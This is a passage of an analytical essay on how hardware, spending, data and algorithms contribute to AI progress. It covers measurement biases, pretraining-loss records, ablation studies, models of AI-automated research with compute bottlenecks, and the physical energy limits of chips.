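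To see how the bias works, suppose that ten times as much compute adds 10 points to a model's score. In a given year, a rich company uses ten times as much compute as a poor one, and its better engineers use methods that add another 10 points, so its model scores 20 points higher. A researcher who assumes the two companies have equally good software will conclude that ten times as much compute adds 20 points.

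The following year, the poor company gains 10 points without using more compute. Its software has improved by the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute. But the researcher thinks a tenfold increase is worth 20 points, so they count the 10-point gain as half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The bias reverses if the poor company has the better software. If this narrows the difference between the two models to 5 points, the researcher thinks ten times the compute is worth only 5 points, so the same 10-point improvement looks like a hundredfold gain. The real gain is tenfold in every case, but the researcher could report 3, 10 or 100 depending on which company, if either, has the better software.

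To solve this problem, researchers would need to know how good each company's software was, or train models themselves with old and new methods at several levels of compute. More data of the same kind would not be enough. In 2025, Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimated a threefold gain per year, with a range from 2 to 40.

Another error arises when developers train a model to do well on particular benchmarks without making it equally good at real work, which makes software progress look faster than it is. Ho thought this called for only a small correction, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

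### How much of the gain is better data?

A tenfold efficiency gain per year is hard to explain by better network designs alone. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. It uses only some of its weights for each token and has other refinements, but Ho did not think such changes could account for a gain that large.

The researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of the gain came from data. Developers trained early language models on lightly processed web pages. They now filter text heavily, adjust the mixture of sources, and generate synthetic data, which is text written by other models to teach particular skills. They also buy data, and Ho notes that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

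In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of training recipes from that of training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations from different years, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

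With a budget of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 over the period, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements worked mostly independently. If their effects multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold per year, and data account for about two-thirds of it on a logarithmic scale.

That total is much lower than Ho's best guess. The experiment used only public methods and left out post-training. It also used roughly 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute, and some improvements save more compute in larger models.

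The split of progress between better data and better model design might also change with model size. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit especially from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for useless text. Large models can learn from far more text, and filtering too strictly would force developers to repeat the same text many times. Many improvements in network design made more compute usable by keeping large training runs from failing or running out of memory. Tests on small models can't measure that benefit.

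When a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model. The reduction in compute then looks like pure software progress, even though it depended on compute already used on the large model. Some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found rapid progress, so uncounted compute cannot be the whole explanation.

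### Money, chips and software

John Crox measured 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute. Software contributed a factor of 3, and growth in training compute contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5. That 3.5 is the product of annual growth in spending on the largest training runs (about 2.6-fold) and in price-performance (about 1.35-fold).

The next table divides the growth in effective compute among the three sources, using those two rates and different estimates of software progress. The shares are calculated on a log scale and rounded.

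| Software gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Spending | Price-performance | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 7-fold | 49% | 15% | 36% |
| 3-fold | 10.5-fold | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| 10-fold | 35-fold | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| 50-fold | 176-fold | 18% | 6% | 76% |

In every row, cheaper computing contributes least, although Moravec and Waltz based their dates on it. But the shares do not show what would have happened without cheaper chips. Companies might never have spent billions of dollars on training at 2012 prices, and some of the software improvements would have been useless with little compute.

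The growth rates of hardware price-performance and spending have both changed. Price-performance, weighted by what customers bought, has recently risen about 1.5-fold per year, while Anthropic's spending on computing has grown fourfold per year. If all of that spending had gone into training individual models, their training compute would have grown about sixfold per year.

Training compute seems to have grown much more slowly than 3.5-fold per year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. These included some of the world's most capable models at the time of their release. Google's PaLM had used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2022, and growth at that rate would have led to about 3.8 × 10^26 by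 2026.

McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than other companies, which may use more compute. But Anthropic's figures show that a company's computing budget is now a poor guide to how much compute it used to train any one model. Much of the budget goes to running models for customers and doing experiments, and those experiments may produce the better software.

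### OpenAI's record of prediction error

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI post by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how well OpenAI's models predict text after pre-training, before any post-training. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of the training data.

The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in the test text. A perfect predictor would score 0. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

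Pachocki associates these seemingly small steps with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. The model at 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. He adds that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 per year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Under a standard scaling law, steady growth in compute should reduce the loss by less each year, so the acceleration needs some other explanation.

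OpenAI attributes its progress mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This explanation does not separate hardware from software, since research improves software and investment in computing buys hardware. OpenAI did not publish the training compute for each model, so outsiders cannot calculate how much each contributed.

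The ratio of seven also depends on an unusually flat starting period. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through post-training and reasoning models, so some of the later acceleration may reflect a return to pre-training after a long pause. Mowshowitz also mentions doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the test used little text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact.

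Converting the losses into effective compute requires a number that nobody knows. Some of the test text is impossible to predict, so even an ideal model would have some loss E. Suppose that the loss follows the law

L = E + k/C^γ,

where C is effective compute and k and γ are constants. To get from a loss of L1 to a loss of L2, effective compute has to grow by a factor of

((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/γ).

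With an illustrative γ of 0.1, going from 0.99 to 0.76 takes a 14-fold increase in effective compute if E is 0, and a 7,400-fold increase if E is 0.6. The record is good evidence that pre-training sped up in 2026, but we can't determine from it how large the combined gain from hardware and software was.

Comparing companies is also difficult, because they use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only because OpenAI let it use the same test and the two companies' models use the same tokens. MAI-2 scored 0.819, about the same as the pre-trained version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

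### What prediction error leaves out

Pre-training loss does not measure anything a model gains in post-training. Reinforcement learning, for example, teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, but it does not change the loss of the pre-trained model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss record in reply and gave this limitation as a reason not to rely on loss alone.

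Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, which combines many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predicted text almost equally well, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Much of that gap came from reinforcement learning (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5, a larger model, predicted text better than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but it scored lower than both o1 and o3. In this case, a new kind of training raised capability more than a larger pre-training run did.

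Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a similar change across the industry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at those conditions, which may explain the exception.

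The same change could explain a later acceleration at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported in 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the difference. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* objects that progress at OpenAI also doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year later than OpenAI, in which case its models should keep improving at the new rate without accelerating further.

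A few estimates express the gains from post-training as equivalent increases in training compute. Tom Davidson and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a single post-training improvement usually raised performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. In a 2025 comparison by Ho and Arden Berg, early reasoning models matched other models' scores in science and mathematics with about a tenth of the training compute.

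These gains depended on hardware as well as software. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of computing because a model attempts each problem many times, and reasoning models then use more computing for every answer. Companies publish too little about how much computing they use for post-training for anyone to estimate reliably how fast it is improving. The evidence on how to divide credit between hardware and software is therefore most limited for these gains, which were the largest source of progress between 2023 and 2025.

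## Could software advance quickly on a fixed stock of computers?

Software improved quickly between 2012 and 2025, but developers also used more compute every year. We therefore can't tell directly from those years how fast software would improve if companies had only the chips they already own. The answer depends on whether new methods need ever more compute to improve results, and on whether researchers can find those methods without larger experiments. The question matters more now that AI has started to do research itself, because copying an AI researcher is much quicker than building a chip factory.

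### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replacing one component at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

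The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales the numbers passing through its layers. A better way of marking each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer output formula for the network's units gave a 1.17-fold gain. Newer schedules for shrinking the corrections during training gave less than a 1.05-fold gain.

These gains overlap. The separate results for four changes made since the original Transformer of 2017 multiply to a 3.55-fold gain, but when the team reversed all four together, the difference was only 1.33-fold. They compare an ablation, which reverses a change in a modern model, to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

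The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the mid-2010s, and found the Transformer 7.9 times as efficient. For changes the team didn't test, published estimates of the gains are about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Together, these gains multiply to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

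### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted the results to the scaling law L = E + k/C^γ, where C is training compute and E is the unavoidable error, set at 1.9. The exponent γ, which determines how quickly the error falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The move from LSTM to Transformer raised γ much more than the later refinements did, which barely changed it and so save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

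To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33. The Transformer's efficiency advantage therefore grows roughly as C^0.33, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by a little over 2.1. The 2017 Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a large training run in 2023, it would be about 1,300 times as efficient.

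Part of that advantage depends on how developers divide their compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended that developers with ten times as much compute train a model with 5.4 times as many weights on only 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that text should grow about as fast as the number of weights, and used this balance for a model called Chinchilla. The table shows each change's share of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

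| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 recipe | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of text and model size | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930-fold, which some articles still cite. The revised total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold per year and is a factor of 6.5 below the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Better data or many small improvements might explain the difference.

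### How far to trust the extrapolation

The Transformers in these experiments had between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and the team ran the final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. Reaching the scale of a large 2023 model means extending the fitted curves to tens of thousands of times as much compute, so a small error in the exponent can change the result greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the error they had measured at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though scale-dependent changes still made up most of it.

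The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for training large Transformers, but few have done the same for large LSTMs. Such settings can matter a lot. An older training procedure long seemed much worse than the usual one for Transformers until researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. But every model in the study read passages of only 128 tokens. This probably hides some of the Transformer's advantage, because recurrent networks tend to lose information from the beginning of a long text.

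Earlier studies disagree on whether a model's design affects how quickly it improves with scale. A speech study found that Transformers improved faster than LSTMs, while a machine translation study found little difference among designs, including a Transformer-LSTM hybrid. The team also ran no experiments on training data, which accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in Patel and Han's tests.

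Scale dependence also makes the measured rate of software progress depend on which older method is the baseline. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by about 63 percent per year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold. The developer could therefore report rapid software progress by comparing its models with LSTMs, without having invented anything.

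Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow software progress substantially. They are right about gains from existing inventions. For example, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM stops growing if the largest training run stops growing.

The size of the stock matters as well as its growth. At 10^16 FLOP, software improved only about 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of Moore's law would give. A laboratory with enough chips for runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP throughout the period would have seen the full 3,360-fold gain without buying any more. Today's large companies are closer to that laboratory's position. Nobody knows whether there is a design that improves on the Transformer's exponent by the same ratio. If there is, and the two designs are equally good at 10^15 FLOP, then a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new one would match a Transformer trained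 with about 2,000 times as much compute.

### When AI does the research

If AI can do AI research, better software produces more or better AI researchers, who improve the software again on the same chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), existing algorithms influence the search for new ones both directly and by making AI more capable of research. A common way to model the process is

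dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of software, measured by how much work it gets from a given chip. R is research effort, and c is a constant. λ describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and at lower values some of the extra effort is wasted. β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed amount of effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so the percentage gain shrinks over time.

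Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = c A^(λ−β),

with a new constant c. If λ/β is greater than 1, growth speeds up as software improves, and if the ratio is less than 1, growth slows down. The table assumes that β is 1 and that software takes a year to double for the first time.

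| λ | Time for the first doubling | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten, a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 year | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1 year | 3.5 years | 20 years |

If λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, and A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. No real process can do that, so the formula must stop working before then. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the one before, but A would still double ten times in twenty years, which is a large improvement.

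A λ of 1.2 is hard to believe by itself, since doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. But a λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 has the same ratio, and growth still accelerates, though more gently, with each doubling taking about 7 percent less time than the last.

Researchers can estimate the ratio from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew at a steady rate, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case

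λ/β = (growth of software) / (growth of research effort),

with both growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale. As Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains, estimates that show AI software growing faster than research inputs are the usual evidence that the loop would accelerate. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI.

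The ratio depends heavily on the growth rates assumed. Suppose that research effort has grown fourfold per year, as Anthropic's spending on computing has. If software has improved threefold per year, the ratio is log 3 / log 4, or 0.79. If it has improved tenfold, the ratio is 1.66. Estimates of past software progress include both values, so we can't tell from them whether growth would speed up or slow down. Counting only human researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than computing budgets, would raise the ratio in both cases. This would be right only if extra researchers could have made the same discoveries without the extra chips.

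### Do experiments need more computers?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists experiments, running the AI systems that do research, and training the next model as separate places where a shortage of compute could hold back progress. On a fixed stock of chips these uses compete, so a chip that is running an AI researcher can't be used to test that researcher's ideas.

A simple formula shows how serious this could be. Let L be the amount of research labour, whether human or AI, let K be the computing available for experiments, and let

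research output = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/K).

If research labour (L) and computing power (K) are both 1, output is 1. With K fixed, ten times as much labour raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Even unlimited labour can't raise it above 2, because the researchers spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. It equals 0.5 in this formula. If σ is close to 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, so additional researchers are useless without more of it. If σ is above 1, labour alone can raise output without limit. In a similar formula with σ equal to 2, a hundred times as much labour multiplies output by about 30.

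*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of σ for research on leading AI models, based on measures of research computing and wages. Economists can infer σ from how companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, σ is above 1 if companies spend a larger share of their budgets on computing and below 1 if they spend a smaller share.

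In Whitfill and Wu's baseline model, labour and computing were strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop software progress from accelerating. Their alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, and its estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, was about 0. They made this adjustment because a company with ten times as much computing can run no more full-scale tests than before if its largest models also take ten times as much computing to train. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data are limited, and they plan randomised experiments to measure σ directly.

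How quickly software could advance on a fixed stock of computers depends largely on whether researchers have to test ideas at full scale. The history of the Transformer suggests that small tests can be misleading, since its advantage over the LSTM was only about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP. A design might even do worse than its rivals in small models but better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make such inventions both harder to discover and less useful.

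However, their own study is evidence on the other side, because it detected the difference between the exponents in models with fewer than 30 million weights. Even at full speed, three days on eight V100s is only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/1,500 of the 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. A laboratory could look for better exponents the same way, by training each new design at several small sizes and measuring how fast its error falls. But the team knew which designs to compare, and their wide range of totals shows how uncertain a prediction from small models can be.

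More efficient software could also relieve the shortage of chips. If a new method halves the compute needed for each experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, which has the same effect as doubling K. This helps if experiments can stay the same size, but not if developers use every saving to train larger or more capable models and need to test new ideas on those.

AIs doing research might also get more from each experiment. Trammell mentions that they could develop better "research taste", the ability to pick promising ideas, much faster than people can. An AI that chose experiments twice as well would need half as many for the same result. The formula above leaves this out because it includes only the amount of labour. But better taste doesn't help when only a full-scale run can answer the question.

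### When people still do part of the work

Until AI can do every part of research, human labour can also be the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit. Suppose that AI can do a share α of research tasks, people have to do the rest, and σ, now for substitution between tasks, is below 1. Even with unlimited effective compute, research capacity can't exceed

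L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the amount of human labour. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the limit is four times what people could do alone. At 90 percent of tasks it is 100 times, and at 99 percent it is 10,000 times. If σ is near 0, the same three shares give limits of only 2, 10 and 100.

Each improvement in AI's abilities matters more as people do a smaller share of the work. A company's progress might speed up only a little for years while AI takes over one task after another, then speed up a great deal once only a few tasks are left to people. Making AI workers more efficient can't substitute for improving their abilities, because it doesn't help with tasks they can't do.

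### Dividing the work among AI researchers

Trammell thinks software progress could still face a limit even after AI can do all the research. A second identical factory doubles the output of goods, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds nothing useful, because a discovery only has to be made once. More researchers help only if they can divide the work, do different parts at the same time and combine the results.

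The usual model allows for some of this waste through λ, but it sets no limit on speed. If λ is 0.5, making progress a hundred times as fast takes 10,000 times as many researchers, and a company with enough chips could in principle run that many AI researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory today, they can't double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to think of improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over.

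He uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that helps people or machines divide up research, such as Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but that automation could reverse this.

The effect on the feedback loop depends on how quickly this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing number of AI researchers, the loop is unaffected. If it falls somewhat behind, progress can still accelerate, but more slowly. If it falls further behind, automation may raise the growth rate once but not make growth keep accelerating.

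The earlier formula can illustrate these cases. If the number of researchers who can usefully work at once limits progress and grows as A^q, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λq−β). With λ at 1.2, β at 1 and a first doubling that takes a year, ten doublings take 5.8 years if q is 1, 7.9 years if q is 0.9, and ten years if q is about 0.83, because growth then doesn't accelerate.

Some of the limits come from the experiments themselves. A training run contains many steps that depend on earlier ones, much like the serial part of a program in Amdahl's law. If an improvement requires six successive rounds of testing and each round takes a month, it takes six months no matter how many researchers work on it. More chips allow more tests to run at once, but shortening each test requires faster chips or better methods.

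Trying every combination of weights at once wouldn't work either. A model with 10 trillion weights of just one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take up so much space that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

AIs that do research also have to avoid repeating one another's work. In some ways they are easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and notes. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually train AI researchers to differ more than human colleagues do, though he considers today's models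 much too alike.

The argument identifies a missing quantity but doesn't estimate it, and hardly anyone has tried to measure it. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same task for a fixed time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, the small model from the public speedrun. Researchers would look for the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work, and check whether better coordination software raises it. Because NanoGPT takes little compute to train, a good result wouldn't show how well AI researchers could divide up experiments on large models.

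### What Google DeepMind has seen

Google DeepMind already uses AI heavily in its research, so its experience offers a more direct test. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that AI wrote more than 75 percent of DeepMind's production code. It also reports that the share of code changes staff delegated entirely to AI agents rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. The rest still needed human work. People were also still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs went wrong. The company's index of Gemini's abilities, based on 92 tests, rose by 0.091 points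 per month before April and by 0.118 points per month from then on.

The 30 percent increase in speed was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with either no acceleration or a moderate one. DeepMind's assessment also drew on a survey of just 12 senior managers and specialists. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

A small effect is roughly what the limit on partly automated research implies. If AI could do only 11.9 percent of research tasks and σ were 0.5, unlimited computing would raise research capacity by at most 29 percent. The comparison is rough, because code changes are only one part of research and AI also contributes to changes that people finish. But it shows how AI can write most of a company's code without making its research much faster.

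Six weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident. In a Financial Times interview at the end of November, he attributed the faster pace of Gemini releases and improvements to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to develop its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out that he gave it only part of the credit and did not say how large the effect was.

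The two statements don't necessarily conflict. Kavukcuoglu spoke after the release of a newer model, Neon, and AI's contribution may have grown since the October assessment. He may also have been describing a real benefit that was too small or too recent to stand out in the index. He gave no figure for the effect, so the October measurements remain the better evidence.

Neither statement describes progress on a fixed stock of computers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects, so DeepMind's researchers were getting more chips as well as better AI assistants. Vihan Jain, who leads DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the process speeds up when a team stops asking for raw chips and asks for an allowance of Argon's time. This suggests that some researchers now value AI labour more than additional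 experiments. But Argon also runs on chips, so the team would still be asking for computing power.

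## What could drive progress over the coming decades?

Companies have increased training compute mainly by spending more, and no company can multiply its spending every year for decades. Later progress will depend on how much chips can improve and how much software improvements can reduce the need for compute.

### Smaller transistors and shorter wires

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. In a "3-nanometre" manufacturing process, the transistors' control terminals, or gates, are about 48 nanometres apart. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap in which this distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If transistors shrank by the same proportion in both directions, a chip would hold 1.6 times as many, an increase that would have taken 16 months at the pace of Moore's law.

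Physics would allow much smaller transistors than today's. Estimates of the narrowest workable gate range from 0.5 nanometres, the size of one repeating unit in a silicon crystal, to about 3 nanometres. A transistor is about five times as wide as its gate, so the smallest would be 2.5 to 15 nanometres wide. On NVIDIA's H100, transistors are on average about 100 nanometres apart. Even at 15 nanometres, the same area would hold about 44 times as many transistors, if chipmakers could manufacture them and keep them cool.

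Some of the heat comes from current that leaks through transistors when they are off. With an older, flat design, the 80 billion transistors on an H100 would waste about 520 watts this way. Chipmakers cut the loss to about a hundredth of a watt by wrapping each gate around a raised fin of silicon.

Lowering the voltage would save energy too, because the energy to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage. At 0.2 volts instead of today's 0.7, each signal would take about a twelfth as much energy. But the current through a transistor changes at most tenfold for every 0.06 volts, so lowering the voltage makes on and off harder to tell apart. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, a transistor carries only four times as much current when it is on as when it is off, too small a difference for reliable circuits. The roadmap's forecast is 0.6 volts, which would save about a quarter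 of the energy.

Moving data probably uses more energy than arithmetic does. By Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and fetching one from external memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, as much as 530 operations. At a given voltage, the energy to charge a centimetre of wire has hardly changed since 2007, so apart from lowering the voltage, the main way to save energy is to shorten the wires.

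Stacking chips can reduce the energy needed to move data, because a connection between two layers can be much shorter than a wire to a neighbouring chip. Lowering the energy of a memory access to that of sending a bit across a chip would cut it to about an eighth. NVIDIA already stacks memory chips on one another, but puts the stacks beside the processor. Memory on top of the processor would be closer but harder to cool, because both layers would have to lose heat through roughly the same surface.

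Lower precision can contribute less than it has so far. A multiplying circuit needs about a quarter as many transistors when the numbers are half as long, so going from 4 bits to 2 could reduce the count by another factor of four, but only if models still work well when each weight can take just four values.

Specialised chips could perhaps cut the number of transistors needed per operation by a factor of ten. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is ten times as many as the multiplication itself needs. Most of the extra transistors control the chip or move data. A chip built for one kind of neural network could omit some of them, but it would be useless if researchers switched to a different kind.

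### The minimum energy of a computation

A computer erases a bit by setting it to a known value, such as 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the memory becomes more orderly. The laws of thermodynamics require the memory's surroundings to become more disorderly by at least the same amount, which they do by absorbing heat. The least heat that erasing a bit can release is called Landauer's limit, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

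Moravec used a similar minimum in 1976 to compare the brain with the PDP-10. A machine operating at that minimum could match his estimate of the brain's rate, 4 × 10^13 bits per second, on less than a millionth of a watt. He believed the brain used 40 watts, which made it about 10^-8 as efficient as physics allows. The PDP-10 used 10 kilowatts for 8.5 million bits per second, an efficiency of about 10^-18, ten billion times lower than the brain's.

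Most of that gap arose because the comparison counted switches in the brain but instructions in the computer. When Moravec calculated the efficiency of a single logic gate instead, he got 10^-10, which was only a hundred times worse than a neuron, and a newer kind of gate was already as efficient as a neuron.

Real chips can't run at Landauer's limit, because random heat would keep flipping their bits. Ho and colleagues estimated that a reliable transistor needs at least 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch. They also assumed that a 4-bit operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors, and that each switch charges at least one wire. Combining these ranges gave a typical limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits, or 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits, so this estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement.

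The 2023 paper's estimate of the limit is uncertain by about a factor of five either way. The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled roughly every 2.7 years. At that pace, chips would reach the limit around 2044, or between the late 2030s and 2050 given that uncertainty.

Whether chips are already more efficient than brains depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power we accept. The table assumes that a brain uses 20 watts.

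| Computing equivalent to a brain | Brain's operations per joule | H100 compared with the brain | Limit for ordinary chips compared with the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | 3 times better | 580 times better |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 36 times worse | 6 times better |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | 3,600 times worse | 17 times worse |

Ordinary chips could overtake the brain in energy efficiency after about 14 years of progress from the H100 if matching the brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, but they never would if it takes 10^17 FLOP/s.

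Landauer's limit applies only to computers that discard information. An AND gate, for example, discards information when it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs produce that output. A reversible computer keeps enough information to reconstruct every input from the output. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), such a computer has no known minimum energy in classical physics, provided its circuits also recover the energy they use. Ho and colleagues left reversible computers out of their calculation because building them would mean redesigning chips almost completely.

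Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, cost about $3,000. If chips were free but no more energy-efficient, computing would be only 11 times cheaper.

### Brain-inspired chips

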